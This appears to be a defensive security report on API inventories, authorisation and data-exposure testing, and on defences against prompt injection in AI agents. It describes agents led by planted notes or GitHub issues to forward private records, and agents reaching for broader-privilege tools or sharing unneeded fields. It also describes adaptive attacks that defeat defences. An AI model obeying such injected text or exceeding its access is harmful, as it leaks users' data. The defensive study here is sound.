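A company can't remove a tool or close an endpoint it doesn't know about. Chandramouli and Butcher (2025) write in *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* that most organisations have gaps in their API inventories, even if they manage other inventories well. They attribute the gaps to teams that build APIs separately, mergers that bring in other companies' systems, and developers who add endpoints for testing or debugging without documenting them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guidelines as SP 800-228 and updated them in March 2026.

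### Three records of one API

A security team can build an inventory from three records. The API description, often written in the standard OpenAPI format, lists endpoints and their parameters. Traffic logs show which requests callers have sent. The code and configuration contain the routes, the addresses where the program accepts requests.

Suppose a team compares these records for the office worker's calendar service:

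| Endpoint | In the description | In recent traffic | In code or configuration | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/v2/events` | Yes | Yes | Yes | It is documented and in use |
| `/export-all` | No | Yes | Yes | A developer added it for a colleague and never documented it |
| `/v1/events` | Yes | No | Yes | Version 2 replaced it, but nobody switched it off |
| `/test/reset` | No | No | Yes | Testers left it behind |
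| `/rooms` | Yes | No | No | Developers removed the feature but not its description |
| `/badges` | No | Yes | No | Another team's program answers at this address |

Security specialists call an undocumented endpoint such as `/export-all` a shadow API, and an outdated one such as `/v1/events` a zombie API. Chandramouli and Butcher explain that shadow APIs often bypass security review, and that zombie APIs may lack protections the company introduced later.

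The comparison can miss some problems. If one old program still called version 1, `/v1/events` would appear in all three records, so the team also needs to know each endpoint's version and owner. The comparison also wouldn't have singled out the 22 open endpoints at McKinsey, because they were in Lilli's public documentation. NIST's guidelines therefore recommend that an inventory include each API's owner, its traffic and error rates, and whether its security policies are in force.

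A team that has no API description can create one from traffic. *Advancing Practical Automated Security Testing for Web Applications* (Pan, 2025) presents a program for this, Trailblazer. A browser extension records the API requests while a person uses a website. Trailblazer then identifies the endpoints, works out the structure of the requests and writes an OpenAPI description. It can find only the endpoints that the person's clicks trigger, so it would miss one that only an agent calls. The team should also collect traffic from the agent's own program.

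### What to record about an agent

An endpoint inventory covers what a service offers, but a company also needs a record of what each agent can reach. For the office assistant, it might look like this:

| Item | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | List events, send email | Request the current tool list from each server and compare it with a saved copy |
| Credentials | A token for viewing all the worker's calendars | Try one operation it should permit and one it should not |
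| Dormant agents | A travel agent that is still active but has had no users since March | List all active agents by date of last use |
| Onward connections | An expenses agent that can take over part of a task | Follow test calls to the last service they reach |
| Memory | Notes that the assistant keeps between conversations | Find out who can add to them, directly or through a document |

The last two items are easy to omit because they don't appear in the assistant's tool list. An expenses agent may have access to payment records that the assistant lacks. Similarly, ServiceNow's record-management agent had access that its ticket reader didn't use. Dehghantanha includes writable memory in the attack surface because an instruction planted there can affect later sessions. The inventory should also list the software framework that runs the agent, since a flaw in it could let an attacker run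 code. Dehghantanha cites research that found 19 such flaws in 11 frameworks.

An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine describes how these records go out of date. A company gives an agent broad permissions so that a pilot runs smoothly. The pilot becomes part of daily work, but nobody narrows the permissions or takes responsibility for reviewing them. It offers no data on how often this happens, though Google's old Maps keys gained access in a similarly gradual way. The article recommends giving each agent its own identity, since agents that share a service account look the same in the traffic log. Reviewers should also ask whether an agent can take irreversible actions, and what limits apply to its retries and destinations.

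### Measuring an attack surface

In the 2000s, Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing at Carnegie Mellon University developed a way to measure a system's attack surface. Their metric counts the resources that an attacker can use to send data into the system or get data out of it. These resources are methods (operations such as deleting an event), channels (such as network connections) and data items (such as files that outsiders can edit).

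Each resource has a damage potential, d, and requires some effort, e, from the attacker. For methods, damage potential depends on the privileges the method runs with, and effort depends on the access rights a caller needs. The resource's contribution is d/e. Adding up the contributions gives one total for each kind of resource:

(Σ d/e for methods, Σ d/e for channels, Σ d/e for data items)

Here is the first of these totals for a small calendar service, with invented weights:

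| Method | Who can call it | Damage potential | Effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the service is running | Anyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| List one's own events | Employees | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Delete any calendar | Administrators | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The total is 6. If the company let every employee delete any calendar, the effort for that method would fall to 2, its contribution would rise to 4.5, and the total would be 7.5. A team can use such totals to compare two versions of the same service. They measure opportunities for attack, so a service with a low total may still contain a serious flaw. They also depend on the weights the team chooses.

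The metric is less useful for agents. In the calendar example, deleting a calendar takes more effort because the caller needs an administrator's account. But if an administrator's assistant can delete calendars, an attacker may only need to send the administrator a meeting invitation containing instructions. The metric can count the invitation as a data item, but the damage the invitation can do depends on the assistant's other tools, and the effort depends on how likely the model is to follow the instructions. Both can change even if the calendar service doesn't. The metric also covers only attacks, so it misses an agent that sends a card number to an auditor by mistake.

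Dehghantanha proposes measuring what agents do, using metrics such as an unsafe action rate calculated from records of their actions. This would cover the model's behaviour, but only in tested or logged situations.

### Counting the routes between tools

The metric also adds up resources one at a time, which understates the risk from combinations of tools. Suppose the office assistant has six sources: its calendar, email, files, staff directory, travel bookings and expense records. It also has four sinks, with which it can send an email, post a chat message, share a file or invite someone to a meeting. Data from any source can go to any sink, so the number of direct routes is

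6 × 4 = 24

Removing the file-sharing tool eliminates six routes, one from each source, and leaves 18. Removing a source instead eliminates four. Either change would shorten an inventory of ten tools by one.

Some tools are both a source and a sink. For example, a tool that opens any web address retrieves the page, but the agent can also use it to send private data to the website's owner by putting the data in the address. Adding this tool brings the assistant to seven sources and five sinks, and raises the number of routes from 24 to 35.

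The count treats all routes as equal, though sending an expense record to a stranger is much worse than posting a meeting time in a team chat. It also leaves out longer routes, which a tool call graph like AgentRaft's can trace. It is mainly useful for finding routes that a team has never tested.

### Exchanging identifiers between two accounts

A common test for missing ownership checks uses two accounts with the same permissions. Suppose a tester creates accounts for Ana and Ben, and each has one calendar event:

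1. The tester signs in as Ana, opens her event and saves the request.
2. He replaces the identifier of Ana's event with that of Ben's, keeps Ana's token and sends the request.
3. He sends the same request with Ben's token. If this fails too, the identifier may be wrong, and the refusal in step 2 proves nothing.
4. He repeats the test for operations that change or delete an event, then signs in as Ben to see whether his event is intact.
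5. He sends Ana's request again with an identifier that doesn't exist.

If step 2 returns Ben's event, the service did not check who may read it. The tester should read the response itself, because some services report success but return an empty record. Step 4 includes checking Ben's account because a service could make the change and then return an error.

Step 5 tests for a smaller leak. Chandramouli and Butcher point out that a service may answer 403 (permission denied) for an object that exists and 404 (not found) for one that doesn't. A caller who can't open any events could still use the difference to learn which identifiers are real. If the identifiers were customers' names, this could reveal a company's customer list.

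The test can also miss flaws when access checks work for whole records but not for individual fields. Ana may be allowed to open an event that Ben has shared with her, but not to read his private notes on it. The tester has to compare the fields the API returns to her with those it returns to him.

The tester should send these requests directly to the API as well as through the assistant. If he asks the assistant for Ben's event and it refuses, the refusal may come from the model, and a differently worded request might succeed. A direct request with Ana's token removes the model from the test. But this isn't enough if the assistant uses a shared service account, because the calendar service then never receives Ana's token when she uses the assistant. The tester can then replace the model with a short script that writes the tool call, and see whether the assistant's program stops it. He should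 repeat the test at every entry point to the same function, to catch flaws like BodySnatcher.

### Deleting fields from a response

The identifier test doesn't reveal whether a permitted response contains too much, a problem that OWASP's *Testing for Excessive Data Exposure* (2026) covers.

A search for field names such as `password` finds only obvious leaks. *Mockingbird*, by Xia, Sun and colleagues, describes a less obvious one in Microsoft's CMT, which academic conferences use to manage submissions. CMT's API returned a field called `StatusId` that let authors learn the outcome of their papers' reviews early.

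Pan's program EDEFuzz looks for fields that a web page doesn't use, whatever their names:

1. A tester records the steps that load a page, together with all the requests and responses.
2. EDEFuzz replays the recording from a simulated server on the tester's own computer and saves the page's structure.
3. It deletes one field from the API response and loads the page again.
4. It compares the two structures. If they are identical, it flags the field as excessive.
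5. It restores the field and repeats the process with the next one.
6. A person decides which of the flagged fields are sensitive.

The structure in steps 2 and 4 is the Document Object Model (DOM), a browser's internal representation of a page. If D_origin is the original and D_mutated is the version without the field, EDEFuzz flags the field when

diff(D_origin, D_mutated) = 0

For example, an API response might contain a parcel's delivery date and the recipient's phone number, while the tracking page shows only the date. Deleting the date from the response changes the page, but deleting the phone number doesn't, so EDEFuzz flags the number. Using a simulated server avoids sending thousands of requests to the real website. It also prevents an unrelated update to the website from being mistaken for an effect of the deletion.

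Pan tested EDEFuzz on several Australian websites and found that 98.65% of the fields it flagged were excessive. He also ran it on 69 of the world's 200 most popular websites. Altogether, he found five leaks serious enough to report to the owners, all of whom acknowledged them.

Xia and colleagues got much worse results when they ran EDEFuzz on eight open-source web applications. Only 68.1% of the fields it flagged were excessive, and it found 63.2% of all the excessive fields. Results varied widely between applications. It correctly identified no excessive fields in one, while over 94% of its flags were correct in another.

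An application may need a field even if deleting it leaves the page unchanged. It may store the value for a later request, and Xia and colleagues counted such fields as necessary. A page can also change for unrelated reasons. The progress bar in a music player moved between loads, so EDEFuzz misclassified many unnecessary fields as necessary.

Xia and colleagues compared EDEFuzz with their own program, Mockingbird, on a benchmark they had built. Still, they had five specialists identify the necessary fields by reading the applications' source code, and their explanations for the errors are convincing. Mockingbird follows each field through the page's code to see where it ends up. Of the fields it flagged, 83.9% were excessive, and it found 96% of all the excessive fields. It took less than three minutes per application on average, compared with about 48 for EDEFuzz, which has to reload the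 page for every field.

### When an agent reads the response

Neither program works on an agent without changes. There is no page to compare, and Mockingbird can't follow a field through a language model as it does through a web page's code. Comparing the model's answers word for word wouldn't help, because the model may phrase the same answer differently each time.

A tester can instead check whether the agent still completes the task when a field is removed. In the payment example, she would first define success as an email to the auditor with the correct date and amount. She would then run the task repeatedly with the full payment record, and the same number of times with one field deleted, such as the card number. If the agent succeeds as often without the card number, the task probably doesn't require it.

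The number of runs matters because agents sometimes fail by chance. Suppose deleting a field makes the agent fail in one run out of ten. The probability that 20 independent runs will all succeed anyway is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The tester would therefore have about a one in eight chance of seeing no failures and wrongly concluding that the field was unnecessary. Testing hundreds of fields this way would take a lot of work, so it makes sense to begin with the tools that return the most sensitive records.

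The tester also has to check which calls the agent made. An agent that can't find the amount in the payment record might search the user's email for it and still send the right figure. The task would succeed, but only because the agent used broader access. Duplicate fields can mislead her too. If the record contains the amount twice, deleting either copy alone makes no difference, even though the agent needs one of them. After testing the fields separately, she should delete all the apparently unnecessary ones together and run the task again.

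The result applies only to that task, and it doesn't show whether the agent would have passed the unnecessary fields to anyone. To find out, the tester can fill those fields with unique invented values and search the agent's outgoing calls for them. The search finds exact copies but would miss a paraphrase, such as "she is 43" in place of a date of birth.

### What OWASP and NIST recommend

Three of the ten risks in OWASP's API Security Top 10, last revised in 2023, concern authorisation, as Chandramouli and Butcher note. Number 1 is the failure to check access to an object, which the identifier test is designed to detect. Number 3 is the same failure for an object's fields, and it includes the over-exposure that EDEFuzz is designed to find. Number 5 is the same failure for functions, as when any user can run an administrator's operation. The list also includes poor inventory management,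 at number 9.

OWASP released a separate list for agentic applications in December 2025. It covers risks the API list doesn't deal with directly, including misuse of legitimate tools, poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents. A company that builds agents needs both lists, because Lilli and BodySnatcher involved ordinary API flaws, while the agent in the GitHub attack used only operations its user was allowed to perform.

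NIST's guidelines go further than a list of risks and recommend specific controls, which private companies may adopt voluntarily. They divide the controls into basic ones, which every organisation should start on immediately, and advanced ones, which it should choose according to risk:

| Stage | Basic controls | Advanced controls |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Describe every API, keep an inventory with owners, and plan how to retire old versions | Label each field with the permission it requires and the kind of sensitive data it contains, and compare descriptions with live traffic |
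| In use | Encrypt all traffic, and check both the calling program and its user | Inspect the contents of requests and responses more closely |

Checking both the program and the user is especially relevant to agents. If a calendar service identifies only the employee behind a request, it can't give her AI assistant less access than she has.

Chandramouli and Butcher suggest that organisations with limited resources may benefit most from the basic controls. This is reasonable for APIs in general, since labels on fields help little if anyone can call the endpoint. But a company connecting an agent to customer records has good reason to label those fields early, given how often AgentRaft's agents over-shared.

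### Scanning the internet for exposed AI services

A company can also look for its own services from the outside, as an attacker would. The security company Intruder used this approach to look for exposed services in 2026 and described the results in an article for The Hacker News. Its researchers found hosts to examine by taking website names from certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. They examined just over two million hosts with one million exposed services.

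Some of these hosts ran Ollama, a program for running language models locally. The researchers sent "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a connected model, and about 31% (roughly 1,600) answered without asking for a login. Across all the servers, 518 of the models were well-known commercial ones, so a stranger might be able to use them at the owner's expense.

The researchers also found more than 90 exposed installations of platforms for building agents, in sectors including government and finance. At one, visitors could see the complete workings of a company's chatbot and a list of its credentials. The platform hid the passwords and keys themselves, but according to Intruder, an attacker could still have used the tools connected to them. Changing a workflow could also have redirected data or altered the chatbot's answers.

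Many of the projects Intruder examined have authentication turned off by default, which helps explain why so many owners had left their services open. A company that installs such software without changing its settings can expose its tools.

The article is a contributed piece that ends by promoting Intruder's scanning service. Intruder claims that AI infrastructure was more vulnerable than any other software it had investigated, but gives no comparable figures for other software. The 31% applies only to servers that listed a model, not to all Ollama installations, most of which may not be reachable from the internet. The researchers sent only a greeting, so they couldn't tell how many servers were businesses' live systems and how many were experiments or decoys. The count of servers that answered is stronger evidence than Intruder's broader claims, because it comes from a simple test that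 others can repeat.

### How much to document

If an API description is vague, an agent may choose the wrong tool or guess an argument. But a full description also helps attackers, as Lilli's API description helped CodeWall's agent.

Security testers need API descriptions too. When Pan compared Trailblazer with Schemathesis, a testing program that works from an OpenAPI description, he couldn't run Schemathesis on two of the systems because they had no official description. A company that tries to hide its API from attackers by not writing a description may therefore make its own testing harder.

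Hiding the API description also does little to protect endpoints that a public website or app uses, because an attacker can collect the same traffic that Pan recorded through ordinary browsing. It is more effective for endpoints that produce no visible traffic, such as `/test/reset`, but the company should usually delete those anyway.

Chandramouli and Butcher call security through obscurity "no security at all", yet they advise making internal details, such as software versions and the names of internal systems, hard to discover. These positions are compatible. An agent that lists meetings has no use for the calendar service's database version, so leaving it out doesn't affect the agent's work. The agent does need the name and format of every parameter, and removing those would make it less reliable.

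A sensible compromise is to write complete descriptions and share them only with the developers, testers and agents that need them. Secrecy can't replace a missing permission check, because a former employee may have a copy of the description or an agent may repeat it. The company should still test each endpoint as if its description were public.

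## Narrowing what an agent can reach and receive

Suppose a user asks an agent to email her auditor the date of her latest payment. The agent has about a hundred tools, and its tokens give it access to all her accounts and her email. The payment record has the six fields from the AgentRaft example, including the card number, plus a note from the shop she paid. The agent may send the auditor the card number along with the date. If the shop has put instructions in the note, the agent may also forward the whole record to a stranger.

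A developer can intervene at several points, from the list of tools the model receives to the data that comes back.

### Hiding tools until a step needs them

The agent doesn't need an email tool while it reads the payment record. If the tool isn't on its list at that moment, the shop's note can't make it send an email. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a program called Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG) that rebuilds the list before every step.

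RACG needs a short contract for each tool, which states the facts the tool requires, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it needs. It works out a chain of tools that leads to the goal and offers the model only the next one or few. A tool of medium or high risk stays hidden until

R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s

s is the set of facts established so far, R is the set of facts the tool needs to run, and α is the set of facts that authorises its use. In the payment example, R for the email tool might contain the payment date, and α might contain `recipient_confirmed`. RACG would offer the payment reader, then a tool that asks the user to confirm the auditor's address, and only then the email tool.

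RACG scores each chain by adding the number of calls to a risk penalty multiplied by a setting λ, and picks the chain with the lowest score. The penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. Suppose the goal can be reached by one high-risk call or by four low-risk ones. With λ at 0.5, the shortcut scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the longer route scores 4, so RACG picks the shortcut. It then hides the shortcut because nobody has authorised it, and the task fails. With λ at 2, the shortcut scores 9, so RACG takes the longer route. In the researchers' tests, the agent failed half of the tasks that needed an authorised action at the lower setting and none at the higher one.

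Iyer and Babu tested seven models: Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B, and Amazon's Nova Premier, Nova Pro and Nova 2 Lite. With a simpler filter that ignored risk, every model made the attacker's call in 25% of trials. With RACG, no model made the call, and all seven still completed every task that needed an authorised action. RACG used about 17% more tokens than the simpler filter because it added confirmation steps.

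The researchers built the benchmark themselves, and its attacks used three fixed wordings that did not adapt to the defence. The identical 25% for seven very different models also reflects the design, because the simpler filter exposed the dangerous tool early in 20 of the 80 tasks and every model called it every time. Where possible, the researchers forced the models to pick a tool, so a model that would have declined may have had little choice. The test therefore confirms that an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, but it is weak evidence of how well models resist the instruction.

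RACG also depends on who can establish the authorising facts. When injected text could set them, the attack again succeeded in 25% of trials. Once the email tool appears, RACG does not limit what the model writes in it. The shop's note is still in the context, so the agent may confirm the auditor's address and then send the email to somebody else, or send the auditor the card number.

### Tools shaped to a task

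A developer can remove some of those choices by writing a tool for the job, instead of one for each endpoint:

| Design | What the model sees | What the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| `get_payment` and `send_email` | The whole record | The payment, the recipient and the text |
| `get_latest_payment_date` and `send_email` | The date | The recipient and the text |
| `email_payment_date_to_auditor` | A notice that the email has gone | Whether to call the tool |

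The last tool is an ordinary program that reads the record, copies the date into a fixed message and takes the auditor's address from the user's settings. Neither the card number nor the shop's note reaches the model. An attacker who got instructions into the context some other way could make the agent call the tool unnecessarily, but the auditor would only receive the same date again.

The drawback is the number of tools required. A record with six fields has 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible selections of one or more fields, which is more tools than a developer will write. The developer could write one tool with a parameter for the fields, but then the model would choose the fields again. In the PrivacyPeek tests, agents often requested a whole record when two fields were enough. A reasonable compromise is to write special tools for frequent tasks that involve sensitive data, and to make fields such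 as the security code unavailable through any tool.

Task-shaped tools also lose much of their value if the general ones remain on the list. Training can make a model more likely to prefer the narrow tool, but an agent can't choose `get_payment` if it isn't on the list. A company with many task-shaped tools may still need a program to select among them, because in Iyer and Babu's simulation, sending all 100 tool descriptions at every step took about 22 times as many tokens as sending RACG's short lists.

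### Tokens tied to the user, the service and the task

Even a narrow tool may run with a token that grants broad access. If the payment tool holds the user's general token, anyone who takes over the tool's server could also read the user's email.

OAuth has an extension called token exchange that lets a program swap a broad token for a narrower one. For the payment task it could work as follows:

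1. The agent's program sends the user's token to the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. It names the payment service as the audience, meaning the service that should accept the new token, and requests permission to read payments.
2. The authorisation server checks that the user has this permission and that the program may act for her. It returns a token that expires within minutes.
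3. The payment service checks the token's audience, expiry date and scope, and whether this user may see this payment.
4. The program obtains a separate token for sending email.

The new token can identify both the user and the agent, so the payment service can check both, as NIST's guidelines recommend.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to accept only tokens issued for them. Since June 2025, it has also required clients to name the intended server when they request a token. A malicious payment server therefore can't use the token it receives from a user to impersonate that user on the email server. MCP does not require token exchange, so a company that wants it must set it up through its own authorisation server.

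In the example, these measures limit the damage from a stolen token or a compromised server, but they don't prevent the agent from emailing the card number. The agent uses the payment token to read the record and the email token to send a message, as intended. A scope is usually a broad label such as "read payments", and few services are likely to offer one for only the date of the latest payment. A later OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program describe a permission in detail, such as access to a single payment, but only if the service supports it.

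Each exchange adds a request, and narrower permissions can mean more consent screens. The benchmarks for comparing agent defences don't vary the agent's tokens, so they provide no attack or task success rates for this control.

### Checking each call against a policy

A token limits which operations an agent can perform, but usually not the arguments it supplies. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks the tool name and arguments of every call. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

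A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it sees any outside data. For the payment task, the policy might allow the agent to look up the auditor in the user's contacts, read the latest payment and send an email to any address. After some calls, the model proposes an update based on the result. For example, when the contact search returns the auditor's address, the model can propose limiting the email tool to that address.

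An attacker could try to influence these updates, so Progent compares each new policy, P′, with the old one, P. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the update is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically applies updates that narrow an agent's permissions. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the old and new permissions, so persuasive text in a tool's result can't affect the comparison.

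Suppose only three addresses exist: the auditor's, a colleague's and a stranger's. The first policy allows emails to all three, and the update after the contact search leaves only the auditor's. If the shop's note then causes the model to add the stranger's, the new policy allows two addresses instead of one. Progent detects this expansion and requests approval.

The order of the calls matters. If the agent reads the payment before it searches the contacts, the first policy is still in force and permits an email to the stranger. A stricter first policy could leave out the email tool until the agent knows the address, but adding the tool later would expand the policy, and someone would have to approve that.

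Progent would stop the stranger from receiving the record if the policy had been narrowed in time, but the auditor would still receive the card number unless the policy also restricted the text of the email. Progent's rules can restrict the text to a pattern, such as a fixed sentence followed by a date, but the agent could then send only messages in that form.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the environment also used for AgentRaft, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. The researchers also tried three attacks aimed at Progent itself, including instructions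 telling the policy writer to permit more tools, and these raised the success rate only slightly.

### Tracking where data came from

Progent looks at the arguments of a call but not at where they came from. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, records the origin of every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work between two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program, but it never reads outside data. The quarantined model reads outside data but has no tools. For the payment task, the plan might be:

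```
record = get_latest_payment()
date = ask_quarantined_model("Find the payment date", record, Date)
send_email(auditor, date)
```

CaMeL's own interpreter runs this program. The shop's note can mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a date. It can't add a line to the plan, so the agent never forwards the record to a stranger. The card number also stays out of the email, because the plan sends only the variable `date`. The shop could still make the agent report the wrong date.

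Each value carries a label listing its sources and who may read it. Before every tool call, CaMeL runs a policy that checks these labels and allows or refuses the call. If the payment record is labelled for the user alone and the date inherits that label, a strict policy would refuse to send the date to the auditor, even though the user asked for it to be sent. So the deployer needs a rule for such cases, perhaps one that lets the user share her own data with a recipient she has named.

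CaMeL checks a call only when the agent is about to make it, so a long task can fail at its last step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the plan before any tool runs. For example, it can check that no route through the plan sends a message to a recipient taken from untrusted data. If the plan fails the check, the privileged model receives an explanation and can write a new plan. CaMeLoT can reject a safe plan because it considers loops repeating any number of times, including numbers that could never occur.

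SAMOS takes a simpler approach that doesn't change how the agent plans. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes it as a gateway that all of an agent's MCP calls pass through. A tool's developer or an administrator labels the tool high or low for the confidentiality of what it reads, and separately for where it writes. The gateway keeps one label for the whole session and updates it after each call.

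Ntousakis applied SAMOS to the attack on GitHub's MCP server. After the agent reads a public issue, the gateway marks the session as low. When malicious instructions in the issue lead the agent to try to open a private repository, the gateway blocks the request because a low session may not read high data. This works even if the model treats the instructions as legitimate.

The payment task is harder for SAMOS. The payment reader would be labelled high, and an email tool that can reach outsiders would be labelled low. A rule against moving data from high to low would block both the email to the stranger and the one to the auditor, because the session's label doesn't distinguish a date from a card number. The developer could add a separate tool that writes only to the auditor and label it high, but the check would still let an agent use that tool to send the card number. Ntousakis suggests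 a similar division for GitHub, with one tool for public files and another for private ones.

The thesis reports one case study and no attack or task success rates. It also assumes that the tools behave correctly and that people label them by hand.

### What other researchers found

Progent and CaMeL have performed much worse in some tests by other teams. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), an attacking program rewrote its instructions over six rounds, based only on which attempts had succeeded. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, used fixed attacks of a different kind. In one of them, a buyer claims a refund of $1,074.99 and cites a false policy, while the order record authorises $899.99. The agent would have issued a refund anyway, so the attack changes only the amount.

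Both teams also tested DRIFT, which checks calls against a plan and uses a language model to filter suspicious instructions out of tool results.

| Defence | Tested by | Agent's model | Attacks adapted? | Attack success, without and with | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | Ma and colleagues (AutoDojo) | GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 52.4%, 7.7% | Down by 7 points at most |
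| Progent | Zhang and colleagues (Amazon) | Five models | No | 17.0%, 15.4% | 95.3%, 74.9% |
| CaMeL | Zhang and colleagues (Amazon) | Five models | No | 17.0%, 1.3% | 95.3%, 13.3% |
| DRIFT | Ma and colleagues (AutoDojo) | GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 52.4%, 6.4% | Down by 18 points |
| DRIFT's filter alone | Zhang and colleagues (Amazon) | Five models | No | 17.0%, 6.6% | 95.3%, 98.0% |

Amazon's five models were Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

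The type of attack explains much of the difference in Progent's results. AgentDojo's attacks usually try to make the agent do something unrelated to its task, which requires a tool or recipient that the policy doesn't allow. Amazon's attacks use the expected tool but alter an amount or text. Progent blocked only 5 of the 64 harmful calls that GLM-5 attempted and 3 of the 52 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the payment example, a similar attack would be a note from the shop giving a false payment date. The agent's email would go to the right person through the right tool, so a policy that allowed any text wouldn't block it.

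The agent behind CaMeL's 1.3% figure completed only 13.3% of its ordinary tasks. An agent that rarely finishes anything is hard to misuse, so the low figure doesn't show how much of the protection would remain in a version that could do the work. Zhang and colleagues wrote CaMeL's policies and labels for their own environments, and another team might have chosen more workable ones, but other tests show a similar pattern. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% on newly generated cases, with 27.5% of tasks completed. In AutoDojo's tests, CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

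Results for "CaMeL" can also come from quite different systems. *MetaPI* (2026) tested it with a default policy that allows every call, so any protection came from writing the plan in advance. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-like control to command-line agents. Neither clearly reduced attack success, and Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with task results. These figures apply to that team's adaptations, but they suggest a defence built around well-defined tools may not transfer to a command line.

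On Amazon's tasks, DRIFT's filter did better than Progent on both measures. However, it depends on a model recognising malicious text, so it is vulnerable to better-worded attacks. AutoDojo's adaptive attacks more than doubled the success rate against the full DRIFT system on every model tested, though the rate started low. The filter also missed false statements about the current situation more often than direct instructions. A false payment date, for example, looks much like a true one. Attacks that used false statements succeeded 12.1% of the time, compared with 2.4% for those that used direct instructions.

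### Removing fields from the response

For the card number, the simplest remedy is to keep it out of the model's context. The program that receives the payment record can copy only the permitted fields:

```
allowed = ["date"]
result = {field: record[field] for field in allowed}
```

A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones. If the payment service later adds a field for a backup card, a list that forbids only `card_number` and `security_code` will let the new field through, while a list of permitted fields will leave it out until someone decides that the agent needs it. Filtering fields complements row-level security, which limits the payments a query returns but not the fields in each one.

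The filter works best close to the data. If the payment service applies it, the MCP server never receives the card number. Filtering in the agent's program still keeps the number from the model, but only after the server's operator has seen the whole record.

After filtering, the agent in the example receives only a date. It never reads the shop's note, and it can't send the card number to the auditor unless it finds the number elsewhere, such as in a receipt in the user's email. Filtering is less effective when the agent needs a free-text field. If the task were to summarise the shop's note, the filter would have to let the note through, along with any instructions or account numbers in it. Checking that the date field contains a date would keep instructions out of it, but would not show whether the date was correct.

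Filtering, like narrower tools, has a drawback, since the agent can't tell the user which card she paid with. Adding the last four digits to the list would solve this without exposing the whole number. The AgentRaft study didn't measure how many tasks filtering would keep agents from completing.

Error messages need the same treatment. The details should go in a private log, and the caller should receive only a short code, but that code must still tell an agent what to do next. If every failure produced the same message, the agent couldn't tell a temporary fault from a refusal, and in ToolPrivBench, agents often responded to temporary faults by choosing a tool with broader privileges. Three or four fixed messages would be enough for most purposes, such as "try again later," "correct this parameter," and "stop because the user lacks permission."

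Progent's default refusal message is less safe. It explains why the call broke the rules and adds, "Please try other tools or arguments". This message helped the agent finish its tasks in Shi and colleagues' tests, but an agent following a malicious note could use the same explanation to look for a call that the policy permits. A safer message would tell the agent to continue the user's task without describing the rule.

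### Lost flexibility

People use agents partly because they can't specify every step in advance. If a user says, "Send my auditor whatever she asked for," the agent has to read the auditor's email to find out what to do. A policy written from that request alone can't list the right fields. RACG can't identify a clear goal, and CaMeL's privileged model has to write a plan without reading the email the plan depends on.

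These open-ended requests are also the most vulnerable to attack. AutoDojo divides tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of tasks where outside text determined the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the two more specific groups. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% in every group, partly because they often limited the agent to read-only tools when the request was vague. This also prevented the agent from performing the action the user wanted.

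The best reply to the objection is that the agent can ask the user what she wants. It could read the auditor's email with read-only tools, then ask her whether to send the payment date and amount. Her answer would make the vague request specific enough for the program to write a narrow policy. This takes some of her time, but much less than specifying everything at the start. Asking would be unnecessary for harmless work such as sorting newsletters, where the agent can have more freedom because it has no access to payments.

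### Who writes the rules

All these controls need someone to describe what is allowed. RACG needs a contract for every tool, SAMOS needs labels, and CaMeL needs policies. Even a tool's risk can be hard to classify. The two people who labelled the tools for Iyer and Babu's benchmark disagreed about cases such as a tool that only creates a draft email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hand-written Progent policies are error-prone, and that the guarantees depend on those policies being correct and complete.

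Progent uses a language model to write the policies. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%, and the rate stayed below 5% with every policy-writing model tested. Human knowledge still helped on ASB, where hand-written policies reduced the rate to zero, compared with 3.9% for automatically generated ones.

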